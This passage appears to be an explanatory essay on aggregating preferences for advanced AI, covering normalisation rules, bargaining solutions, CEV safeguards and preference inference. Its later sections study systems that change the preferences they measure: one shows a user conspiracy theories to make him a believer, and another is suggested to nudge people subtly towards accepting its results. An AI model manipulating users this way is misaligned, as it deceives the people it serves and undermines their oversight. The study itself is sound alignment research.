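Thomas Cederborg applied this to a very powerful AI system in *A Problem Shared by Many Different Alignment Targets* (2025). He assumes the system knows everyone's utility function perfectly, gives all the functions the same variance and maximises the sum over billions of people. One of them, Bob, cares only about whether the system builds the exact successor he has in mind and hands control to it. Ordinary people have a huge number of options close to their best and a huge number close to their worst, since small changes to a good world usually leave it good. Cederborg concludes that Bob would get his way even if everyone else thought his successor the worst possible outcome. He says the two absolute-difference rules have the same problem.

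By the formula, the gap is 2 for an ordinary person with half the options near the top and half near the bottom, and about √*n* for Bob, who has one good option out of *n*. With a million options, he outvotes about 500 people under variance, about 250,000 under mean absolute difference and about 500,000 under mean absolute deviation. To outvote eight billion under variance, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is a small number when the options are designs for machines. In one of Cederborg's examples, each person's representative can have anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, which allows about 10⁴⁰ designs for just two people.

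Few people, if any, are like Bob, but the objection needs only one such person among billions, and full information might not change what he wants. Counting only self-regarding preferences would exclude his wish about the successor, but not an equally narrow wish about his own life. Designers could cap each person's weight, or use the zero-one rule, under which Bob counts no more than anyone else. They would then face the problem raised by Otto's case. A system that estimated variance from a sample would almost certainly miss Bob's only good option and treat him as indifferent to everything.

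In the comments on Cederborg's post, a reader doubts that anyone will build an AI with a goal based on everyone's wishes, because one that follows instructions is easier to make and more attractive to its makers. Cederborg answers that building an instruction-following AI first wouldn't rule out building the other kind later. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to come after a more limited AI, and whoever controls that AI may later choose such a goal.

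People can also pretend to be single-minded. Suppose Ben claims that C is worth 0 to him instead of 10. His standard deviation falls from 5 to 4.33, and B, the option he wanted, now beats A by 2.55 to 2.38 under variance. Armstrong notes that any rule of this kind sometimes rewards lying, unless it ignores everyone but one person or picks options that are worse for everybody. He credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance resists such distortion in some cases where the liar doesn't know what others want.

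### Equal say and equal welfare

Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more from anything it receives than others lose by giving it up. A utilitarian who could measure those gains would have to give the monster everything. Normalisation removes this problem. If the monster feels everything 1,000 times as strongly as Ana but makes the same choices, its utilities differ from hers only in scale, and any of the normalisation rules gives them both the same numbers.

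Whether this is a good result depends on what normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several aims. Someone might claim that people's utilities do have the same range or variance, in which case there are no utility monsters. Someone else might accept that the monster feels more, but think it unfair to give it more influence for that reason. Others might think that there is no fact about how people's utilities compare, but that we still need a common scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between these aims, and they disagree with one another about whether we can learn anything about how theories really compare by giving them an equal say.

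The difference also matters in more ordinary cases than the monster's. Suppose we knew that an evening at a concert would benefit Iris and Jon equally, by 10 units each. Iris also gets severe migraines, each 100 units worse for her than an ordinary evening, and Jon never does. If these are the only possibilities, Iris's scale has a length of 110 and Jon's has a length of 10. Under the zero-one rule, preventing a migraine counts as 100/110, or about 0.91, and sending Jon to the concert counts as 1, so a system that can do only one sends Jon to the concert. A broader list of outcomes that included torture for both of them would reduce the distortion, but the rule would still disadvantage anyone with an unusually large capacity for suffering.

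The philosopher Daniel Hausman drew a more radical conclusion from this kind of unfairness in 1995. According to the summary in Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), Hausman argues that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, and that it is unfair. Because he thinks a tenable theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, he concludes that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences.

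According to an AI-written summary of Hausman's article on the EA Forum (2026), which Hausman called accurate, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whatever she feels. This makes the zero-one rule look natural, because anyone who gets her best option has everything she wants and can't be more satisfied, while anyone who gets her worst can't be less satisfied.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that their own rules show that the zero-one rule isn't the only possibility. This is true if the aim is to give people equal influence. But Hausman was asking how well satisfied people are, and the reply answers him less clearly, because giving Ana and Ben an equal say doesn't make them equally satisfied. Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She also thinks that if his standard for theories of well-being is right, it threatens other plausible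 theories. Hedonism might be one of them, since pleasures are also hard to compare between people.

### A range instead of a number

Each of these rules sets a single exchange rate, but a system may not need one. Suppose one unit of Ana's original utility is worth *k* units of Ben's. Then A beats B only when *k* is more than 10/9. When all four options are available, *k* is 1 under the zero-one rule, 1.19 under the variance rule, 1.29 under mean absolute difference and 1.82 under mean absolute deviation. People who disagree about which rule to use may still agree that *k* lies within a certain range.

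Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that economists had considered only full comparability and none at all, although many ordinary judgements need something in between. In his model, as Pivato describes it, we know only that people's weights lie within a certain set. One option is better than another if it comes out ahead for every set of weights we haven't ruled out. With two people, this is simply a range for *k*:

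| Range for *k* | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | B | C |
| 0.9 to 1.05 | B | Open |
| 1.05 to 1.5 | Open | A |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | A | A |

B beats C in every row, because nobody prefers C. If we knew only that *k* was positive, we could make only unanimous judgements like this one. Narrowing the range of *k* can settle more choices. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) describes how to find the least comparison between people needed to rank a given pair of options.

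Even a very wide range of exchange rates between people's utilities can settle a lopsided choice. Suppose Nero gains 100 units from the burning of Rome and a million other Romans lose 50 each. The fire is an overall gain only if one of Nero's units is worth more than 500,000 of theirs. Rough comparisons leave close cases open, but Pivato argues that they are also enough for many real policies, such as providing emergency medical care or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

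In *Social Choice with Approximate Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2009), Pivato gives two interpretations of cases where we can't say which of two people is better off. There may be a true comparison that we don't know, or there may be no true comparison, because welfare is comparable between people only when the difference is large. More evidence could help an AI system under the first interpretation but not the second.

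Even if *k* has a true value, it isn't obvious how the machine should act before finding it. Suppose the machine thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.6. In Ben's units, A is either 2.8 worse than B or 4.4 better, which averages to 0.8 better. In Ana's units, A is either 3.5 worse or 2.75 better, which averages to 0.375 worse. The machine would pick A if it kept Ben's unit fixed and B if it kept Ana's, so it can't average over its uncertainty until someone has chosen the unit.

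## Bargaining and agreement in place of comparison

An AI system that can't determine how to weigh one person's utility against another's might try to avoid the comparison. Coherent extrapolated volition does this in part by acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. On Arbital's account, nearly everyone would still want, after full reflection, not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The system should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips, but should not intervene in their choice of topping.

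### How much agreement is enough

Yudkowsky sets no threshold, but he lists things that should make a wish count for less. A wish may be *muddled*, like that of a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. It may be *spread*, meaning that the extrapolation can't predict what the person would want, or *distant*, meaning that her present self would struggle to understand it. He also thinks preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

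In the 2004 version, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so the system still has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Strict unanimity needs no such comparison, but it would let one objector among eight billion people block anything.

Where people's wishes don't agree, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. If their wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". This is prudent for a machine that might be mistaken, but inaction also favours some people over others. If the system requires 80% agreement and only 70% of the people in a valley would want a flood barrier on reflection, it builds nothing, and the 30% who would not want one get their way.

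Arbital suggests doing a little more than nothing. Someone who can carry only one kind of juice for two people should bring one that both like. If there isn't one, they should bring a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, using a coin toss or something similar to decide which person gets a juice they like.

Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky came to think that the agreement rules might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, since a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He therefore demoted the rules to features that the system might adopt later.

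### The Nash solution

Bargaining theory offers a more exact way to settle a disagreement without measuring whose wishes are stronger. It starts from a *disagreement point*, the outcome that holds if the bargainers reach no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. For Ana and Ben, this means maximising

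(Ana's utility − her utility at the disagreement point) × (Ben's utility − his).

Option A gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, B gives them 1 and 10, C gives them 0 and 10, and D gives both 0. Let D be the disagreement point, and suppose they can agree on a lottery that picks A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Ana's expected utility is 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*, and Ben's is 10(1 − *p*). The product (1 + 9*p*) × 10(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 4/9, so the lottery uses this probability, which gives Ana an expected utility of 5 and Ben about 5.6.

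Doubling Ana's numbers doubles every product, so the same lottery still has the highest product. Adding a constant to her numbers doesn't change the result either, because it raises her utility at the disagreement point by the same amount. We can therefore apply Nash's rule using only what Ana's and Ben's separate choices reveal.

The rule still contains an exchange rate. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A gains Ana 0.09 and costs Ben 0.1, and at the chosen lottery the rule treats these as balancing. A unit of Ana's utility is then worth 10/9 of a unit of Ben's, which is exactly the rate at which A and B tie. The rule works this rate out from the options and the disagreement point, so a different disagreement point can give a very different result:

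| If they don't agree | Chance of A | Chance of B | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D happens | 4/9 | 5/9 | 5 | 5.6 |
| A coin decides between A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| A happens | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C happens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If C is the default (what happens without an agreement), Ben already has the most he can get, so he refuses any lottery that includes A. No outcome is better than C for both of them, so Nash's formula doesn't strictly apply. But B gives Ana a little more without making Ben worse off, so they should settle on B. If A is the default, Ana has no reason to concede anything.

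The problem of weighing Ana against Ben has thus become one of choosing the disagreement point. When a union and an employer negotiate, the disagreement point is whatever happens if the talks fail. A machine that could impose any of the four options has no such natural default, and Ana's and Ben's preferences don't supply one.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* instead gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain she could get without leaving anyone else worse off than at the disagreement point. With D as the default, Ana and Ben could each gain at most 10. The lottery that gives them equal fractions picks A with probability 9/19, and each gains about 5.3. This solution also does not depend on the units, but it can depend on options that do not affect Nash's solution. If a law limits the chance of A to 50%, Nash's lottery is still available, so his solution stays the same. But the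 most Ana can now gain is 5.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers the chance of A to about 31%.

### A parliament of extrapolated people

With billions of people and many issues, bargainers could also trade. Arbital suggests adapting a parliament that Nick Bostrom proposed for choosing between moral theories. It resembles the parliament of one person's selves, but its members represent different people. Each member has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues that matter most to her.

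Suppose 100 people have 100 points each. Five of them care intensely about animals and spend 90 points each against a cruel practice, for a total of 450. The other 95 mildly favour the practice and spend 2 points each, for a total of 190. The five win, though they would have lost a simple vote. Equal budgets still impose a common scale, since they treat one person's point as worth the same as another's.

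The parliament also needs a fallback in case its members reach no agreement. In Bostrom's original proposal, a member drawn at random then decides as dictator. This seems fair, and it protects minorities, because a majority that offers them nothing risks having one of them drawn.

In a note added to Arbital's account in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg, who argues that this fallback gives enormous power to people who want to harm others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else. An ordinary person's utility is 1 if someone like her wins the draw, −100 if one of the 1% wins, and 0 if the machine does nothing for her. The draw is therefore worth

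0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

She would rather have 0, so her representative would accept a deal in which the 1% take all the machine's resources, as long as they use them without hurting her. If the 1% only wanted to build statues, which she neither likes nor dislikes, the draw would be worth 0.99 to her and she would concede very little. People who want a hell get more than people who want statues because they would do more damage. The objection assumes that they really want a hell, so a rule against bluffing wouldn't help.

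Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the fallback. Designers could instead use the present state of the world, which would remove the threat. But a man who wants everyone else to suffer loses whenever their lives improve. If every deal needed his consent, he could block them all, so the designers might also have to identify and disregard his hostile wishes.

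Arbital describes another safeguard, for a worry that Yudkowsky raised in 2004. He imagined that 80% of humanity might still be selfish after extrapolation and approve a rule that let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would harm none of the voters. At the time, he refused to write a list of rights into the system because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He allowed only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who would look at the result before the system acted.

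The later safeguard works in stages:

- The system extrapolates what everyone alive would want.
- It extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much they contributed. They may only accept or reject the first result, and they should reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they might prefer the alternative.
- If they reject it, the system repeats the extrapolation for everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
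- The contributors vote again. If they reject this result too, the system shuts down.

Arbital argues that people who would disregard others have no grounds to complain about being disregarded. This would remove those who want to create a hell. It would also give the people who paid for and built the machine a veto that nobody else has.

### Choices the procedure can't make

Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, argues that designers still have to make ethical decisions when they tell a machine to follow society's views. They first have to decide who counts (*standing*), how to find out what those individuals want (*measurement*) and how to combine the results (*aggregation*). They can't leave these decisions to society, because society's answer depends on whose views are included and how they are measured and combined. Women in the United States, for example,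 first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes the future count for nothing. Some of the variation came from how the rates were measured. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked how she thinks she should drive would save fuel. Idealising her preferences might resolve the conflict, but the designers would have to choose how to idealise them, including whether she reflects alone or with others.

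Bargaining is one approach to aggregation, but it can do little to resolve some conflicts. Baum describes people who hold certain values absolutely. If one person would accept nothing in exchange for more pollution, and another would accept nothing in exchange for limits on his driving, no trade can satisfy both, and the outcome defaults to the disagreement point.

Who takes part in a bargain may matter most, because a bargain protects only its participants. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that CEV extrapolates the preferences of living humans only, and proposes including every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. He compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only the preferences of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the machine. In the first case, women's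 interests would count only as far as men, on reflection, cared about them. Most people would reject that design even if they thought men would probably turn out to care, and Moret argues that animals are in the same position under CEV. Factory farming suggests that relying on human concern is riskier for animals than relying on men's concern would be for women.

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving animals out. If people would want to protect animals after reflection, the system will protect them anyway. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences. And since animals can neither support the project nor obstruct it, excluding them doesn't start a fight over who controls the system. Moret replies that small children can't obstruct the project either, yet Arbital includes them on the ground that ignoring powerless living people would be unfair. This reply seems right, because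 if fairness is a reason to include babies, a lack of bargaining power is a poor reason to exclude animals.

The worry about strange preferences is harder to dismiss. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it were much cleverer. He replies that even if predators' wishes led to violence, their potential victims would also have a say and would strongly object. One could instead give animals weight by estimating their welfare, but that requires the measure of welfare that bargaining was meant to replace.

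Counting digital minds raises a further problem, because someone could copy them. If we add one exact copy of Ben to the bargain with D as the default, Nash's rule multiplies by Ben's gain twice, and the chance of A falls from 44% to 26%. Moret would give new minds a say only once they exist, and let those already included decide which minds to create. This stops the machine from filling the world with minds that are easy to please, though a majority could still want to create allies.

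Moret does not claim that his proposal is the best one to try in practice. A system designed to value digital minds might create vast numbers of them and, because of an error, miss their suffering. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

### Fairness, power and welfare

Nash's rule treats Ana and Ben symmetrically, but it doesn't measure what the options do for them. Suppose A is an operation that would end years of severe pain for Ana, and B would mainly give Ben a piano. If their preferences between gambles matched the table, the lottery would still be more likely to give Ben the piano than to give Ana the operation.

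The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains in utility, can also favour the person who needs an agreement less. Suppose a rich woman and a poor man have to divide £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Her utility rises in direct proportion to the money she gets. His is the square root of what he gets, because the first few pounds matter most to him. The solution gives him about £33 and her about £67. He gets less because he is more afraid of leaving with nothing, although his need is a reason to give him more.

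Generosity can also leave people worse off. Suppose Ana comes to care about Ben and adds half his utility in each outcome to her own. Her utilities for A, B, C and D become 10, 6, 5 and 0. With D as the default, Nash's rule now picks B for certain. Ana's utility from her own life falls from 5 to 1, and she prefers the old lottery even by her new preferences. Counting only self-regarding preferences would prevent this, if the system could identify them.

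The best argument for bargaining is that it can win people's consent. Nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, and people who would otherwise fight over a machine might accept a procedure before they know its results. Arbital presents this as one of CEV's main purposes. A commenter there objects that if the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence to keep her cooperating. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, who could obstruct the project.

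Bargaining favours the powerful when the disagreement point, which is what happens if no agreement is reached, reflects what people could take or destroy. Designers can choose a fairer disagreement point, such as an equal division of resources, but that may leave a healthy man comfortable and a woman with an expensive illness in misery. To say that it treats them fairly, the designers have to compare the man's level of welfare at that point with the woman's.

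Even with a fair disagreement point, the result depends on what the system believes about each person. Suppose the default is D, which is worth 0 to Ben, but he persuades the system that it is worth 5 to him. He then seems to need an agreement less than he really does, and the chance of A under Nash's rule falls from 44% to 19%.

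## Working out a person's idealised utility from evidence

Ben could mislead the bargaining system because it relied on what he said he wanted. The system could observe his behaviour instead, but behaviour reflects mistakes as well as preferences, and a system that serves idealised preferences has to tell the two apart.

Yudkowsky wants a description of idealised preferences that a machine could compute or at least approximate. He uses chess as an example. A chess program can search through possible sequences of moves once it is told which positions count as a win, but telling it to make good moves, or wise and well-informed ones, gives it nothing to compute. His procedure for the bleach drinker was to model her decisions, separate her values from her beliefs, correct the beliefs and run the model again.

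Suppose Nadia leaves for work without an umbrella on a day with an 80% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella costs her 2 units of utility. At least three models predict what she did:

| Model of Nadia | Chance of rain, in her view | Utility of getting wet | Choice with the correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 10% | −10 | Takes the umbrella |
| Unbothered | 80% | −1 | Leaves it |
| Forgetful | 80% | −10 | Still forgets it |

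If she is misinformed, she expects a utility of −1 from going without the umbrella, which beats the −2 from taking it. With the correct forecast, going without has an expected utility of −8, so she would take the umbrella. If she is unbothered, the correct forecast changes nothing, because going without, at −0.8, still beats taking it. If she is forgetful, the system also has to correct her memory. If the system can't tell which model is right, the procedure fails to separate her values from her beliefs, and a better weather forecast doesn't help.

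Watching her for longer might help. If she takes an umbrella whenever she has heard a bad forecast, she was probably misinformed. But some beliefs and values are harder to separate. A man who is afraid of flying may say that planes are dangerous, accept the accident figures when he sees them, and still be afraid. His remaining fear could be a false belief that he can't get rid of or a dislike of flying itself. The system should perhaps book him a flight if it's a false belief and a train if it's a dislike, but he may not know which it is.

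### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem would remain even if the system could predict everything Nadia would ever do. They call her behaviour in every possible situation her *policy*. They explain it by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, good and bad. The system knows the policy and has to work out the reward function and the planner from it.

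For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. Three very different accounts of Nadia all fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She is rational and has one goal. Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- She reliably defeats her own goal. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.
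- She has no goal. Her reward is 0 for everything, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Since the accounts make the same predictions, no further observation of her behaviour can rule any of them out. The machine also has no safe option, because whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

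Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when they face the same difficulty, gives little help in choosing between the three accounts above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nadia's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any account that fits must generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The three accounts add only a few lines to that program, such as "pick the action with the highest reward", so they are all among the simplest.

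A sensible account of what Nadia wants and where she goes wrong is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include how far each choice departs from what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

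The result about opposites is firmer. Reversing the sign of every reward in the sensible account, and adding an instruction to reverse the signs back before planning, gives a new account that is only slightly longer and predicts the same behaviour. So even if the sensible account were the simplest, an account on which Nadia hates everything she seems to love would be nearly as simple. One could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is very short, but choosing that language would assume the answer.

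The system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Methods that infer goals from behaviour often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random errors. This rules out the possibility that Nadia usually acts against her own goals. But many errors aren't random. If she forgets her umbrella every morning, such a method will infer that she doesn't mind the rain. Other methods assume particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and estimate them together with the person's goals.

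A system could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites here. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But to see that, we would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards.

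People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which designers might be able to copy. But people don't share all of them. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. A system that treats these violations as mistakes can correct them and give the person a utility function, but if it treats them as reasonable, no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents her preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the idea that rational people must maximise expected utility, and argues that using utility functions overlooks the possibility that some values have no common scale.

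### Oesterheld's formula

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from physics alone and tries to define which things have preferences and what those preferences are. Its setting is a *cellular automaton*, a toy universe made of cells that change from one step to the next by a fixed rule. Any pattern on a finite set of cells is a *structure*, so a person and a stone would both be structures in such a universe.

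Each possible utility function *u* is a hypothesis about what a structure *s* wants at time *i*. Oesterheld gives it a weight using Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*u* | *s*, *i*) = *P*(*s*, *i* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*, *i*).

*P*(*u*) is the goal's plausibility before considering the structure, and is higher for goals with shorter descriptions. *P*(*s*, *i* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would choose this structure at this time. Dividing by *P*(*s*, *i*) makes the weights sum to 1. Under this formula, a structure's goals are the purposes for which someone might have designed it.

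Suppose the structure is a heater with a thermostat, and we consider only three goals:

| Possible goal | Plausibility beforehand | Chance of choosing this heater | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 20°C | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0040 | 0.82 |
| Increase disorder | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| None (all outcomes equal) | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.12 |

The heater increases disorder, but so does almost everything else, so someone whose goal was to increase disorder would have little reason to choose a heater. Few structures keep a room at 20°C, so the goal of keeping it at that temperature gets most of the weight despite starting with the least.

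The structure's welfare is the weighted average of the candidate functions, each applied to the whole history *h* of the universe:

*U* = Σ*ᵤ* *P*(*u* | *s*, *i*) × *u*(*h*).

If a history scores 5 for temperature, 10 for disorder and 0 on the constant function, the heater's welfare is 0.82 × 5 + 0.06 × 10, or about 4.7. Oesterheld adds up *U* over all structures and times to get the value of the history for everyone.

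This is a preference-satisfaction theory that counts preferences about anything in the universe, including other people's lives. It allows for some error, because the imagined designer is only roughly rational, but it has no step that corrects a person's beliefs. It assumes that structures suit their goals, which rules out the Nadia who defeats her own goals. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

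Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula makes the problem of comparing utility between people explicit but doesn't solve it, because each utility function still has an arbitrary unit. He sets the problem aside, or hopes that treating everyone alike when inferring utility functions will be fair enough. The preference for short descriptions doesn't provide a sensible scale, because a program can multiply a utility function by 10¹⁰⁰ with a few extra symbols. Functions with enormous numbers could therefore dominate the sum. Oesterheld notes that restricting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1 would avoid infinite values and allow normalisation.

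Counting every structure can also mean counting one person many times. Nadia's brain is a structure, and so is her brain together with one cell of her chair, and both may get weight for her goals. The number of times she is counted may depend on her size and surroundings. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison. He adds that nobody could compute the formula, even for a toy universe, so it is hard to check whether such agents would dominate.

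A companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that the design of such a machine already answers many objections. The machine won't bring about a dictatorship, or have doctors kill one patient for organs that would save several, if nobody wants these things. This works if "nobody" includes everything whose preferences the formula counts. But the essay gives some weight to the preferences of mice, bacteria and even inanimate objects, so the machine might do something that every human opposes.

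### Armstrong's synthesis of one person's preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong proposed a research agenda for constructing a single utility function from one person's preferences. He looks for those preferences in the person's mental models, so as not to rely on behaviour alone. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes she were rich instead of poor, or avoids an alley because she pictures a mugging. Armstrong says that counting these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption.

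Nobody has all their partial preferences in mind at once, so the system has to ask questions or work out what the answers would be. Questions can create the preferences they are meant to discover, particularly when they follow a long, persuasive story. Armstrong therefore allows only *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may not apply there.

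The system then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale, and adds them up according to their strength. It also uses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Suppose Tomas is deciding whether to give away a bonus. His wish to be rich has a weight of 6 and his wish to be generous has a weight of 4, so based on these alone he would keep the money. But he also wants to be a more generous person. He gives the bonus away if this meta-preference is strong enough to raise the weight on generosity to 7, but keeps it if the meta-preference is only a vague aspiration that raises the weight to 4.4.

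Adding isn't always suitable. Tomas might think no amount of money could make up for ceasing to be an honest friend. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong considers a formula close to taking the minimum, which gives most weight to the least satisfied preference. People can also have meta-preferences about the method, such as wanting simple principles to count for more. To avoid circularity, he arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each one affects only preferences at lower levels. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem.

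Armstrong's theory of welfare is also a preference-satisfaction theory, but with only modest idealisation. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system counts happiness and respect among his preferences and steers him away from the date. It doesn't try to work out what he would want after centuries of thought. If he is selfish and content to be so, his utility function will be selfish. This avoids most of the objections to an ideal self, but it means giving up the hope that reflection would improve people's values.

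Extending a partial preference to all possible worlds may take more than a statistical rule. Suppose someone values happy minds and the system has to decide whether that includes a simulated mouse. Her existing preferences may not settle this, so the system would have to reason philosophically on her behalf.

Armstrong wants the method to produce a utility function because a utility function would be stable. He expects people's values to become fixed in the near future and would rather start with an adequate version than let them drift. If *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is right that some values have no common scale, some of the weights would be invented, and the system would make them permanent. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and reports that working through the example suggested a cleaner way to combine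 them.

The agenda covers one person at a time. For groups, *combining individual preference utility functions* considers weighting each person's function by some measure of intensity and adding up the results. This assumes that intensity is comparable between people, as the primitivist assumes strength of desire is. The post also raises the problem of preferences about other people. Armstrong has suggested removing hostile preferences before adding, but affectionate ones would still cause double counting.

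### Systems that change the preferences they measure

These methods treat a person's preferences as something to discover, but a system that acts on people also changes what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which how a person evaluates an action depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

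In one of their cases, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. As he is now, he rates each showing at −100. As a believer, he would rate it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If the system adds up how he rates each step at the time, showing him the material for three steps gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it makes him a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

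| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each step | Becomes a believer, given three or more steps |
| Final | His at the end | Becomes a believer, even with one step |
| Initial | His at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts | The views he would have had without the system | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time | His at each step, with no influence allowed | Left alone |
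| Myopic | His at the present step, ignoring later ones | Left alone |
| Privileged | Whichever the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to have | Left alone |

Leaving Bob alone seems right, but the objectives that do so fail in other cases. If Bob already believed the theories at the start, a system using his initial evaluation would keep him a believer and restore his belief if he began to doubt. In another case, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system using his initial evaluation would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. A myopic system would show people clickbait, which pleases them at first but later makes them lose trust.

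The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence by being very cautious. ParetoUD requires that every version of a person that could come about find the system's conduct at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the believer and the sceptic disagree so sharply that only inaction meets this requirement. For the same reason, a therapy program might be unable to help a patient whose present self rejects the change.

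Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective because it gives authority to one idealised evaluation. They see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose the right evaluation, but choosing it requires a value judgement. The system may still push the actual person away from the chosen evaluation, as it does with Derek.

The numbers don't show which influence is acceptable. Suppose the system coaxes Bob into exercise, which he hates now but would come to love. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but many people would call this help. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all of Bob's possible evaluations perfectly, so better measurement wouldn't remove the problem.

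Oesterheld's sum is open to the same kind of manipulation. It counts a person again at every time step, so if Bob spends one step as a sceptic and a thousand as a believer, the believer's preferences dominate the sum. Armstrong's method protects the measurement from manipulation by starting from preferences at one time and limiting the questions the system may ask. But he expects people to resent a machine that tells them what they really want. He suggests that if the result were safe enough, designers might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it, which anyone who worries about manipulation will find hard to endorse.

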